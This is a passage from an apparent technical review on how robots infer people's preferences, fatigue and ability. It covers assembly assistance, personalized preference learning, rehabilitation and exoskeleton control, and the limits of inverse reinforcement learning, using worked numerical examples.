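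For 19 people, the predictions were right 86.6% of the time. Picking at random among the allowed actions would have been right 54.3% of the time, but random weights on the same features reached 82.8%. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from suitable features and effort ratings, and learning a person's own weights added only about four percentage points. Learning the weights seems to have mattered more for the opening move, when three actions were possible. The method predicted that move correctly for 11 of the 19 people, or 58%, compared with 33% for random weights.

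Some errors show how an estimate can fail in a new task. One person wanted to leave physically hard actions until the end, but in the short task they also happened to leave the mentally hard ones until late. The method therefore inferred both preferences and mispredicted their first action on the airplane. Another person put off attaching a propeller hub, apparently because they thought the propellers might break during the remaining steps, but none of the six features described fragility.

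#### Updating the estimate during the work

*Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (2023), by Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues, adds a robot that fetches parts. The robot starts with weights from the short task and moves towards the parts it expects the person to need. The person confirms the choice before the robot delivers anything. If the prediction is wrong, the robot uses its current weights to simulate several ways the person might finish, adds each to the actions it has seen so far, and fits new weights to these complete sequences.

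A larger error suggests that a feature is missing. If the person does an action more than three steps earlier or later than the robot predicted, the robot shows a list of candidate features, such as how much space a part takes up, and asks whether one of them mattered.

Eighteen people built the airplane with this robot and with one that waited for instructions. Using their recorded actions, Nemlekar and colleagues compared several ways of setting the weights:

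| Starting weights | Updated during the assembly | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| From the short task | yes | 81.8% |
| Random | yes | 79.2% |
| From the short task | no | 76.9% |

The short task helped, but updating during the assembly helped more. The practical benefit was modest. Nemlekar and colleagues report that the predicting robot cut people's waiting time by about 9 seconds in three minutes, but the whole assembly took about ten minutes with either robot. Fourteen of the 18 people still preferred the predicting robot, partly because it saved them clicks.

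Asking about missing features helped more when an important one was absent. In a follow-up with ten new people, the researchers removed the feature for keeping the same part. Accuracy was 71% without the feature and 84% when the robot could ask for it. In simulation, adding features without first checking the size of the error made predictions worse.

The robot can also adjust if preferences differ between the two tasks. With simulated people whose preferences reversed, updating raised accuracy from 62% to 69%. A reversal halfway through building the airplane would probably be harder to follow, because each new fit includes every action since the start, so the weights would mix what the person wanted before and after. The robot could also mistake tiredness for a change in preference when someone starts putting off heavy work, which matters most for assistive and rehabilitation robots.

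These weights are closer to preferences than LILI's vector is, because they concern the person's own effort and habits. But the experimenters had asked everyone to plan for the fastest assembly, so a high weight on keeping the same tool could mean either that the person dislikes changing tools or only that they think changing tools is slow.

### Learning a user code from comparisons

A robot can also ask people to compare outcomes. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), people ranked ways an arm might hand them an object, and the system used the rankings to update its estimate of their preferences.

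A single reward function fitted to many people's comparisons may describe none of them. If half of a group prefers orange to green and the other half prefers green to orange, the best-fitting function gives both colours the same reward. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a hidden code z for each user. Each user's answers follow the Boltzmann rule, with a reward r(A, z) for outcome A that depends on z.

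An encoder reads several comparisons by the same person and returns a mean and a variance for each number in z. The reward model then uses z to predict that person's answers to other comparisons. Training maximises

log P(the user's answers | z) − KL( inferred z, prior )

averaged over users and over values of z drawn from the encoder's output.

Most of this resembles RILI, which also has an encoder, a short vector and a KL penalty. But RILI's decoder is trained to reproduce the rewards that the robot received, while this one is trained to reproduce how the user ranks outcomes. Nothing in RILI's training leads it to separate the two people who always take the orange block, one because they like it and the other because of a sore shoulder. If they instead compare pictures of finished towers, neither has to reach for anything, and their answers could differ. The preference estimate is the reward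 function that z selects, not z itself.

Comparisons reveal only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 100 and 50 explain an answer as well as 50 and 0. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards also varied greatly in scale from one code to another, which made it hard to train one policy for all users. They replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data, which puts every user's rewards between 0 and 1. If a user would choose an orange tower over a green one with probability 0.9 and over a purple one with probability 0.7, the orange tower's new reward, averaged over those two comparisons, is 0.8.

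The robot can also use the encoder's variance to ask for the comparisons that should reveal the most about z. In the simulated tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

Those tasks included moving to a user's preferred place in a maze, putting a box in one of two places on a table, and sorting kitchen objects by function or material. Policies trained on a single reward function tended to head for the wrong place or choose between places at random, while policies with a user code usually satisfied the user they were given. All the users were simulated, so their answers came from the kind of stable reward function that the method assumes. The code is also fixed once the encoder has processed the answers, and the model has no equivalent of RILI's rule for how z changes, so a user whose tastes changed would have to answer new questions.

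Real people's comparisons are less stable. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), participants judged the same 25 pairs of robot paths in three displays. Their answers for any two displays agreed only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. When the answers differed, people viewing a flat screen tended to favour shorter, more direct paths and accept the robot passing closer to a person than they did in virtual reality. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, but the direction of these differences suggests the display affects what people say they prefer.

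*PECAN* (2024) lets people skip the comparisons. It learns a map of styles from demonstrations, and the person clicks a point on the map, such as one for defensive driving. The robot then applies that style to passing, merging and braking. The style is also a learned vector, but the person sets its value, so the robot doesn't have to infer it.

### Saying what matters

Words can identify a feature that a movement leaves unclear. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone might be avoiding the cone, changing lanes or moving nearer to a puddle, and saying "stay away from the cones" settles which. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the two kinds of evidence. One language model marks the features that the person's words refer to. Another proposes a change μ to each weight, with a measure of how precisely the words specify it. The new weight is

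w ← w + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ · σ² + 1)

ΔΦ is the change the push made to the feature, as in Losey and colleagues' update. σ² is small when the words are precise and large when they are vague. Λ is large for features the person didn't mention, which keeps their weights almost fixed.

Suppose Λ is 1, the words suggest raising a weight by 1, and the push alone would raise it by 0.4. The weight then rises by 0.95 if the words are precise (σ² = 0.1) and by 0.45 if they are vague (σ² = 10).

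In simulated driving past a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 with words and pushes together, and 0.59 with pushes alone. A version that updated the weights from words alone did about as well as the combination, though its language models also received a description of the push. When 15 people taught the system using a steering wheel, the combination had a significantly lower error than either alternative. Abi Nader and colleagues think words alone were less effective here because people often said things like "move to the right lane", while the simulated instructions named features directly. Participants found the combined method more understandable and collaborative than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use. As in Losey and colleagues' studies, the experimenters had shown participants the behaviour to teach.

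Other recent methods use language to deal with missing or ambiguous features. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses instructions to mark irrelevant parts of the situation and demonstrations to clarify vague instructions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for features that the demonstrations leave unresolved, since a person who seems not to care about the height of the arm may simply not have thought about it. The robot asks about those features, and the person gives another demonstration. In a study with twelve people, this produced more accurate reward functions than other ways of prompting participants. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets a person change the list of features itself by typing a series of corrections. Its twelve participants taught an arm preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but again the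 experimenters had chosen the preferences.

In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), twenty-four participants described how they wanted a robot to move in various scenes, including its speed and its distance from people. Language models turned their answers into rules and numerical weights. The participants judged explanations of these rules and weights but did not watch a robot act on them, so someone could agree with an explanation and still dislike the resulting behaviour.

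None of these robot studies appears to report how often people's words and actions disagree. The closest evidence comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an experiment with AI agents that made choices on people's behalf. People conveyed their preferences more accurately by making example choices than by writing instructions. Many also misjudged which method worked better for them and relied on the less accurate agent. So when a stated preference conflicts with behaviour, a robot can't assume that the stated preference is correct.

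*QuickLAP*'s formula combines conflicting words and pushes into a single estimate that doesn't show they conflicted. Suppose someone tells the arm to stay farther from the laptop while pushing the arm closer, so that μ is 1 and ΔΦ is −0.4. The weight on distance from the laptop rises by 0.87 if the words are precise but falls by 0.27 if they are vague. Designers could have the robot ask a question when the words and the push disagree strongly, much as Nemlekar and colleagues' robot does when its predictions are far off.

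## Inferring ability and fatigue in assistive and rehabilitation robots

A person in the tower task may stop reaching for the purple block because their arm is tired, not because they now prefer another colour. If the robot confuses the two reasons, it reaches for the wrong block. This mistake is more serious for a rehabilitation robot holding the arm of someone recovering from a stroke, because how much the robot should help depends on why the person has stopped pushing.

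Suppose it takes 40 newtons (N) to hold the patient's arm up, roughly the weight of four litres of water. The patient had been supplying 20 N but now supplies only 10, and the robot makes up the difference. Its force sensors give the same reading in all of these cases:

| Why the patient is pushing less | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| The arm is too weak for this movement | Keep helping, so that the movement succeeds |
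| The muscles are tired | Take over for a while, then hand the work back |
| The patient doesn't want to do the exercise | Ask why, or offer a different one |
| The patient is leaving the work to the robot | Help less |

Weakness and tiredness affect a patient's ability, while unwillingness is a preference. Leaving the work to the robot is harder to classify. Rehabilitation researchers call this slacking, which *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) defines as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small. Patients can slack without deciding to, so slacking doesn't mean that they dislike the exercise. A robot that inferred only reward weights might explain weakness, tiredness, unwillingness and slacking all as a dislike of effort.

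### Taking over when muscles tire

*Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation* (Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that shares a two-handled saw with a person. The robot first follows the person's lead and learns the sawing motion. When the person's shoulder tires, the robot takes over the pushing and pulling, and the person only has to steady their end of the saw.

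The hidden variable is a fatigue level V between 0 and 1 for each of two shoulder muscles. The robot estimates it from electromyography (EMG), which uses electrodes on the skin to record a muscle's electrical activity:

dV/dt = (1 − V) · A / C, when A is at least 0.1

dV/dt = −V · R / C, when A is below 0.1

Here A is the muscle's activity as a fraction of its maximum, C is the muscle's capacity for work before it tires, and R is the recovery rate, which the researchers set to 0.5. The equations have the same form as those for a capacitor charging and discharging.

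To measure C, the researchers ask the person to hold a steady activity of 0.2, and separately 0.5, for as long as they can. They assume that V has reached 0.993 when the person gives up after T seconds, so C is A·T/4.96. If someone lasts 310 seconds at 0.2 and 75 seconds at 0.5, the two estimates of C are 12.5 and 7.6, which average about 10.

If this person saws with an activity of 0.2, V equals 1 − e^(−0.02t) and reaches 0.3 after 18 seconds. The robot takes over at that level. If the person's activity then drops to 0.06, V halves every 14 seconds:

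| Time | Activity | Fatigue V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 s | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 18 s | robot takes over | 0.30 |
| 28 s | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 38 s | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The model is deliberately simple. Its threshold of 0.1 has the odd effect that a muscle at an activity of 0.09 recovers as fast as if it were completely at rest, while at 0.11 it tires, and V reaches 0.3 in 32 seconds. Peternel and colleagues had first tried a standard sign of fatigue, a fall in the typical frequency of the muscle signal, but it was inconsistent during sawing because muscle activity changed so quickly.

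Four men sawed wood and polished a surface with the robot. When the robot took over, their average muscle activity fell from 19.2% to 6.0% of the maximum in sawing and from 17.2% to 4.6% in polishing. This shows that the robot relieved their muscles, but not that V measured fatigue, because activity would fall whenever the robot did the pushing. A better test would be to measure how much force people could still produce at different values of V.

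The calibration also mixes ability with willingness. Participants stopped when muscle fatigue made the task uncomfortable, so someone who tolerates discomfort well gets a larger C, and the robot waits longer before helping them.

A later method, described in *A selective muscle fatigue management approach to ergonomic human-robot co-manipulation* (Peternel, Fang and colleagues, 2019), estimates the fatigue of each arm muscle separately. A learned model estimates the force in each muscle from the arm's posture and the force at the hand, and the robot uses these forces to estimate fatigue. A tower-building robot with such an estimate could check whether the person avoids the far blocks only when V is high. If they also avoid them after a rest, fatigue is a less likely explanation.

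### Learning how much help a patient needs

In therapy, the robot should usually let the patient do as much of the work as they can, an approach called assist-as-needed control. In *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008) developed a version for Pneu-WREX, an air-powered frame that attaches to the arm. The patient moves their hand to follow a target on a screen. The robot pulls the hand gently towards the target, like a soft spring, and adds a force that it has learned the patient needs.

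The learned force comes from 360 numbers, three for each of 120 points spread 10 centimetres apart through the space in front of the patient. The three numbers at each point represent the force, in three directions, that the patient can't supply when their hand is there. The robot blends the forces from nearby points, so it can help more where the patient is weaker. Unlike LILI's eight numbers, these have a meaning that the designers fixed in advance.

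For one position and one direction, the learning rule amounts to

dF/dt = k·e − F/τ

where F is the robot's help, e is how far the hand falls short of the target, k is the learning rate and τ is a time constant. The k·e term adds help when the hand lags behind. The −F/τ term makes the robot forget, by removing a fixed fraction of the help every second. Help therefore persists only if errors keep renewing it. Forgetting mainly affects the points near the hand, so the robot keeps what it has learned about other positions.

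#### Why the robot needs to forget

A patient's motor system seems to follow a similar rule, raising effort when errors are large and reducing it when they are small. Suppose the patient and the robot respond equally strongly to errors, the patient's effort fades by 5% per second, and the robot's force doesn't fade. Each starts by supplying half of the 40 N. As the patient's effort fades, the hand sags slightly and both add force, but only the robot's added force lasts. The patient supplies only 4.5 N after one minute and 1 N after two.

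Now suppose the robot forgets 10% of its force per second. The forces settle when each side regains force as fast as it loses it. Because both respond equally to errors, this happens when 0.1 times the robot's force equals 0.05 times the patient's, so the patient does twice as much of the work. If the patient isn't strong enough for that, the errors stay larger and the robot supplies whatever is missing:

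| | Patient supplies | Robot supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Robot doesn't forget | 0 N | 40 N |
| Robot forgets | 27 N | 13 N |
| Robot forgets, but the patient can supply at most 15 N | 15 N | 25 N |

Wolbrecht and colleagues asked pilot participants to stay passive and raised the forgetting rate until the robot could no longer bring their hands to the targets. They then chose a rate of 0.1, at which even a passive patient could complete the movements.

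#### Tests with stroke patients

Eleven people tested the robot at least six months after a stroke. With its help, all of them reached seven targets spread across the workspace. They then did two sets of 20 back-and-forth hand movements between two targets 30 centimetres apart, one set with the forgetting term and one without.

Without the forgetting term, the robot carried nearly the full weight of the arm for everyone, including people with mild impairments. With the term, it carried less, and the amount depended on the patient. Tracking errors were larger but stayed below 2 centimetres. In another test, patients relaxed for the first five movements and then started trying. The robot with the forgetting term reduced its force once they did, while the robot without it kept carrying the arm.

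The robot's final force also rose linearly with impairment, as measured by the Fugl-Meyer arm assessment, a standard test of movement after a stroke scored from 0 (total impairment) to 66 (no impairment). This is good evidence that the learned forces partly reflect ability, although it comes from only 11 people.

#### When distraction looks like weakness

The learned forces also depend on effort, and Wolbrecht and colleagues describe them as a model of both ability and effort. Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, showed how strongly effort can affect these forces. They used the same kind of controller with people whose left arm was weak after a stroke, and analyzed data from 13 of them. Some of the time, participants also had to click a mouse with their other hand when certain symbols appeared on the screen.

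Without the extra task, participants supported about half the weight of their arm. With it, they supported only about a quarter, the robot supported the rest, and their tracking error doubled. Each test lasted two minutes and the order was random, so their muscles had probably not weakened, but the robot responded to their distraction as if they had lost half their strength.

The researchers then added beeps that became more frequent as the tracking error grew. Effort and accuracy returned almost to their original levels, even though people clicked the mouse about as successfully as before (63% of the time, compared with 65%). The beeps also increased effort when there was no distraction. So when a patient is distracted, changing the feedback may be better than applying more force.

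Distraction had no significant effect on the help given to healthy participants or to stroke patients who used their unaffected arm. However, both groups already needed almost no help, and the healthy participants were much younger than the patients, with an average age of 27 compared with 56.

A robot could respond more appropriately if it could measure attention, but this is difficult. *HemiBot* describes a coaching robot for people who neglect one side of space after a brain injury. The robot measures how they move their arm but not yet where they are looking. An earlier attempt to estimate gaze from head angle produced large errors because parts of the face left the camera's view as people turned. The developers plan to use eye-tracking glasses instead.

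### What the user expects the robot to do

People can also perform badly because they misunderstand the machine. Someone who stops a robot arm short of a cup may be too weak to push the joystick further, or may expect the arm to coast the rest of the way. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) infers this expectation, which it calls the user's internal model, and how it changes with experience.

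Suppose a user wants to move the arm 10 centimetres and believes that it moves 1 centimetre per unit of command, when it actually moves half a centimetre. After each attempt, they revise their belief halfway towards what they saw. Their next attempts to move 10 centimetres look like this:

| Attempt | Believed movement per unit | Command | Actual movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 cm | 10.0 | 5.0 cm |
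| 2 | 0.75 cm | 13.3 | 6.7 cm |
| 3 | 0.625 cm | 16.0 | 8.0 cm |

To infer what a person believes, the robot needs to know something about what they want. If it knows that the user always wants to move 10 centimetres, it can divide 10 by the command to find how many centimetres they expect to move per unit of command. If it doesn't know the goal, it could interpret larger commands as a wish to go farther.

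Tian and colleagues use a more general version of this reasoning. They apply the Boltzmann rule to the user's commands, but score each command by the value it would have if the user's internal model, θ, were correct. This lets them represent a person who chooses sensibly based on a mistaken belief. A transformer predicts the next θ from what the person has done and seen, and is trained to maximize the probability of the observed commands. Calculating the value of each command would generally require the robot to solve a new planning problem every time θ changed. Tian and colleagues avoid this by assuming linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which make the calculation much easier.

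Once the robot can predict how θ will change, it can teach the user. In the example, it could hold the arm back so that the first command moves it only 2.5 centimetres. The user would see the arm move 0.25 centimetres per unit and revise their belief from 1 to 0.625 after one attempt instead of two.

In a user study, people moved a finger in front of a webcam to steer a real robot arm, which software had biased in one direction, around four points on a table. Twelve people provided data for the learning model, and ten others tried the arm with and without teaching. To teach people, the robot exaggerated the bias at first. With teaching, people's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones (p = 0.001). They may also have improved faster, but this is less certain because the effect of teaching did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of the session (p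 = 0.098).

Nobody can observe a real person's θ, so the researchers measured the quality of the commands instead. With simulated users, whose θ they knew, the estimates became more accurate as training progressed. Tian and colleagues also argue that a robot couldn't teach in this way with an implicit latent representation. The robot has to compare the user's belief with the truth, which it can do only if the numbers in θ refer to something definite, such as the arm's bias.

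### Exoskeletons tuned by effort or by choice

A wearable robot can also measure the wearer's physical needs and ask for their preferences. Walking exoskeletons use motors to assist the legs, and the best timing and strength of this assistance differ between people. In human-in-the-loop optimisation, a computer repeatedly adjusts these settings while the person walks, usually to reduce their metabolic cost, the rate at which they use energy. Researchers normally estimate this rate from the person's breathing, but the measurements are noisy and slow to respond, so the procedure takes too long to be practical for many older people and people who have difficulty walking.

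Letting people choose their own settings can be quick and still save energy. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 healthy people walked on a treadmill in a hip exoskeleton and used a thumbstick to adjust the timing of its forces. They found a setting they liked in 10.9 minutes on average. With that setting, they used 16.6% less energy than when they wore the exoskeleton with no assistance. The researchers estimate the saving at 13.1% compared with not wearing it at all, which is in the middle of the range for hip exoskeletons.

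The preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride. To test whether people had chosen the timing that saved the most energy, the researchers moved each timing earlier and later by up to 8% of a stride. This did not significantly change metabolic energy use, so within this range people could choose for comfort without losing much of the energy saving.

Schäfer and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people adjusted an ankle exoskeleton without knowing what the controls did. Participants identified the timing and strength they preferred reliably enough for their choices to be treated as preferences, though the study did not measure whether the chosen settings saved energy.

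People sometimes prefer settings that make them use more energy. In *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, nine of ten people preferred that a hip exoskeleton help them swing their leg forward, though help with pushing it back tended to save more energy. When they compared similar settings, their preferences had no detectable relation to energy use (p = 0.752), although a study of ten people could easily miss a weak relation. They tended to prefer some power to none, and having power usually saved energy.

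Predictability may explain some of these choices. *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* compared an exoskeleton controller that followed the wearer's muscle signals with one that gave nearly the same help at every step. Most wearers felt that the muscle-driven controller had better timing and helped more, but they also found it less predictable, which bothered some of them. They did not necessarily prefer the controller that saved them more energy.

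A robot that assumes people want to minimise effort would therefore choose the wrong setting for some wearers. Conversely, a robot can't infer how much energy wearers are using from the settings they choose. Assistance can also reduce people's sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of their own movements, even when they have chosen the setting. In the study by Schäfer and colleagues, the average score for sense of agency was 0.80 out of 1 without assistance and 0.49 with the preferred setting.

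### How much control people want

Control matters even more to people who depend on a robot for everyday tasks. A person who can't lift a spoon needs help with eating, but that need doesn't determine how much of the meal the robot should control.

People with limited movement can value a robot that does most of a task for them. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), a robot fed yogurt to eight people with motor impairments. It succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, and the only failure happened when someone pressed the stop button by accident. On a five-point scale, participants rated the robot 4.75 for comfort and 4.5 for independence, compared with 2.88 and 3.25 for their usual way of being fed. Their sense of independence seems to have come from something other than moving the spoon themselves.

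Other people would rather do the work themselves. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes users of an assistive arm who preferred steering it to letting it work automatically, even though steering took more effort and about as much time. The arm's mistakes made users much less satisfied when it worked automatically, but its performance hardly affected their satisfaction when they steered. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that error rates affect how much autonomy people will accept.

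For example, suppose a person's satisfaction is 0.7 whenever they steer the arm themselves. In automatic mode, it is 0.9 if the arm succeeds and 0.1 if it makes a mistake. Their average satisfaction in automatic mode is 0.9 − 0.8p, where p is the chance of a mistake, so they would prefer it only if p were below 25%. The robot could not work out this limit from the person's strength or from the effort that automatic mode saves them.

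How much help a person wants probably also depends on how difficult the task is. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) cites earlier evidence that people prefer more help with difficult tasks, even though it gives them less control. Feeding with a robot arm is difficult, so the researchers expected people to prefer more help with it. A person might therefore want the robot to pick up the food but prefer to decide when to take each bite.

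### Newer estimates of fatigue and engagement

Recent biomedical systems use machine learning to estimate a patient's condition from muscle, brain or heart signals, but the evidence from patients is still limited. *A narrative review of AI-driven stroke rehabilitation systems* found that most studies reported accurate movement analysis or improved movement, but patient groups were small and few studies used validated clinical measures of function. Only one study, of a robotic or sensor-equipped glove, reported improvements on both the Fugl-Meyer assessment and another standard test of arm function, the Action Research Arm Test.

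*AI-driven hybrid rehabilitation* describes a system that combines a two-armed robot with electrical muscle stimulation, and adjusts the stimulation when a classifier detects fatigue in the EMG signal. Three men who had had strokes tried it, and their range of motion, muscle activation and strength improved. But these improvements don't show whether the classifier recognised fatigue correctly, and three patients are too few to say whether the fatigue estimate contributed.

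Different measures of engagement can give conflicting results. In *Multimodal Evaluation of Mental Workload and Engagement in Upper-Limb Robot-Assisted Motor Tasks*, 30 healthy people moved their arm by themselves, moved it with partial help, or let a robot move it. They rated the passive movements as less demanding and less engaging. A measure based on heart signals changed in the same way, but the brain-signal measures did not differ between the three conditions. A robot that relied on those brain signals might have failed to detect the lower engagement people reported.

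In other systems, fatigue is mainly a source of error. *FRFNet* describes a neural network that uses brain and muscle signals to recognise which hand movement a person intends, relying less on signals that seem unreliable. The researchers tested it by degrading the muscle signals to imitate fatigue. The network may help a robot keep recognising a tired person's intentions, but this doesn't show that it can measure how tired they are.

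No study of these newer systems appears to have compared an estimate of fatigue or engagement with an established clinical measure in patients. The older Pneu-WREX study provides stronger evidence, because the forces the robot learned varied with patients' Fugl-Meyer scores.

### Comfort now and recovery later

How much a robot should help depends on its purpose as well as the person's ability. If a patient can supply 15 N of the 40 N needed to hold up their arm, a robot that helps them eat should supply at least the other 25 N. In therapy, slightly less might be better, so that the patient has to try harder. In the earlier example, a therapy robot that used the sawing robot's fatigue rule would take over after 18 seconds, when the useful part of the exercise might have barely begun.

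*Human-robot cooperative movement training* expresses this choice as a cost function that combines movement error with the robot's own force. As a simple illustration, suppose the robot minimises

(25 − F)² + λ·F²

where F is its help and 25 − F is how much support is missing. The best value is F = 25/(1 + λ). With λ = 0 the robot supplies all 25 N, and with λ = 0.25 it supplies 20, leaving the patient to find another 5 N or accept a larger error. In the published method, which assists people learning to walk under altered conditions, minimising a similar cost leads to a controller with a forgetting term. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the weight on the robot's force by judgement, so the result is optimal in a technical sense but not necessarily for therapy.

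Reinkensmeyer considers effort essential for recovery and argues that rehabilitation robots must prevent slacking. He knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the comparison therapy. In one, an early version of a robotic walking trainer did nothing specific to prevent slacking, and in the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive.

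These trials are consistent with his argument, but effort may not be the only reason for the results. Secoli and colleagues point out that walking robots may also have given patients the wrong sensory stimulation or too little variety in their movements. Wolbrecht and colleagues did not test whether their forgetting term improved recovery, but they suggested doing so by training two groups with different forgetting rates. Both groups could make nearly the same movements while one worked harder, so any difference in recovery would be easier to attribute to effort.

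Reducing help too far could also discourage patients. Physical assistance lets them succeed at movements they couldn't complete alone, and Reinkensmeyer reports that this increases their motivation and confidence. Some patients may gain little from trying harder. In his group's research, people who had trouble sensing the position of their fingers did not benefit from intensive robotic hand training. About half of people have this problem after a stroke, and a robot that estimates only strength would not detect it.

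Patients may want both comfort and recovery. Someone who chooses the easiest setting today may also badly want to use their hand again next year, but a robot that learns only from choices made during a session would infer just the wish for comfort. The patient and therapist could agree on a value for λ before the session, based on how much difficulty the patient will accept for the sake of recovery. The robot could then adjust its help from moment to moment without treating every drop in effort as a change in the patient's priorities.

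## Testing whether a latent is a preference estimate

LILI and RILI train their vectors to predict the robot's own experience, so the vectors may leave out anything about the partner that doesn't improve those predictions. In the tower task, whether the person enjoys building with a colour affects training only if it helps predict their next block.

Whatever the training objective, the encoder returns the same vector for the person who loves orange and the one with the sore shoulder if both lead to exactly the same record of robot states, actions and rewards, because that record is its only input.

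A vector may still contain preferences. A network can keep information it doesn't need, and a person's preferences may be the best predictor of what they do next. But accurate predictions alone are not evidence that the vector contains those preferences.

Xie and colleagues don't claim that LILI's latent estimates a partner's preferences. They write that LILI learns to influence another agent "without recovering or accessing the other agent's reward function", and they leave adapting to people's needs and preferences to future work. Two of the simulated partners LILI learned to predict, the circling target and the alternating landing pad, have no preferences.

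### When a strategy is also a goal

A strategy may still be a goal. Parekh and Losey give the example of a person who wants the purple block above the orange one, and Xie and colleagues treat a driver's actions as the result of a "high-level intention". If the robot's reward depends on such a goal, the vector must encode what the person wants in some form to predict the reward.

This is a good reason to expect goals in the vector, but a goal is only the outcome a person is pursuing now, while a preference estimate also has to rank the alternatives. Suppose the vector shows only that the person will take the orange block at 30 centimetres. If someone removes that block, we can't tell from the vector which block the person will take instead. A person who likes warm colours might take red, a tired person would take the nearest block, and a person who copies the robot would take whatever it took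 last.

BAIT, the lane-merging method, is harder to classify. Its strategy vector z holds the weights a driver gives to costs such as delay and collision risk, the kind of weights that reward-learning methods treat as estimates of what a person wants. But in Mun and colleagues' model, the driver's belief about the robot, φ, affects the driver's actions only through z, so the model has to represent any change in belief as a change in weights.

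Suppose a driver considers a collision 150 times as bad as waiting. If they think the robot is assertive, they put the risk of a collision from pressing on at 2%. Pressing on is then 3 times as bad as waiting in expectation, so they wait. If they expect the robot to yield, they put the risk at 0.2%. Pressing on is then only 0.3 times as bad as waiting, so they press on. A robot that assumed a 1% risk in both cases would infer a ratio above 100 when the driver waited and below 100 when they pressed on, although the ratio was 150 both times.

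BAIT's weights may therefore predict the driver's next merge well but be a poor guide to what the driver wants in other situations. If an automated taxi used these weights to decide how cautiously to drive the same person, it might take more risks than that person would like.

### How far behaviour can reveal wants

Even a robot that sees everything its partner does can't always work out what they want. Ng and Russell addressed this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) by describing every reward function that would make an observed policy optimal. They assumed a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the state.

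Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, adapt the result to a person who works with a robot. A reward r fits the person's behaviour if and only if

(P_π − P_b) · (I − γP_π)⁻¹ · r ≥ 0 for every action b

P_π holds the transition probabilities when the person follows their observed policy, and P_b holds them when the person takes action b instead. Both also depend on the robot's policy. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ · r is the long-run value of each state, so the condition requires that no single change of action leads to better states on average. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, as does any positive multiple of a reward that fits. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that makes the observed policy look best compared with the alternatives, but they call this a heuristic.

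#### Results for noisy choices

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what remains unknown about the reward function even with unlimited data. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule, two kinds of change to the reward function leave their behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering certain states and subtracts it when the person leaves them. It is mostly harmless because it never changes which policies are optimal.

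The other change shifts reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. Suppose a person who reaches for a far block grasps it 80% of the time and otherwise drops it. A reward of 10 for a grasp and 0 for a drop makes the reach worth 8 on average. A reward of 5 for a grasp and 20 for a drop also averages 8, but it would mean that the person prefers dropping blocks. At this table, both reward functions predict the same choices.

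Now suppose the robot steadies the blocks so that the person never drops one. The reach is worth 10 if a successful grasp earns 10, but only 5 if a grasp earns 5. If a nearer block is worth 7, the two reward functions predict opposite choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the reward may depend on how an action turns out, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can take any values in the new environment wherever the transition probabilities change.

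*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reaches a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. It assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action, that the person follows a version of the Boltzmann rule that accounts for future rewards, and that the observer knows how random the person's choices are.

With five states and five actions, the reward function has 25 values. The five choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so observing the person provides only 20 independent numbers and leaves five unknowns. Observing the same person in a second environment, where actions have sufficiently different effects, can determine the reward function except for a constant that doesn't affect their choices. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in the observed probabilities can cause large errors in the estimated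 reward.

#### When the choice rule is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows a person's planner, meaning how the person turns wants into choices. Without that assumption, even an observer who knows the person's policy and environment perfectly can explain the policy with any reward function by pairing it with a suitable planner.

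Someone who always takes orange might like orange and choose sensibly, have no preference and take orange anyway, or dislike orange and always choose what they like least. Watching the person at more tables doesn't help rule out the last explanation, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every prediction unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the explanations without any real preference are among the simplest, and the fully reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since simplicity depends on the computer language used to measure it. They conclude that designers need assumptions that observation can't supply, for instance that people rarely choose what they like least.

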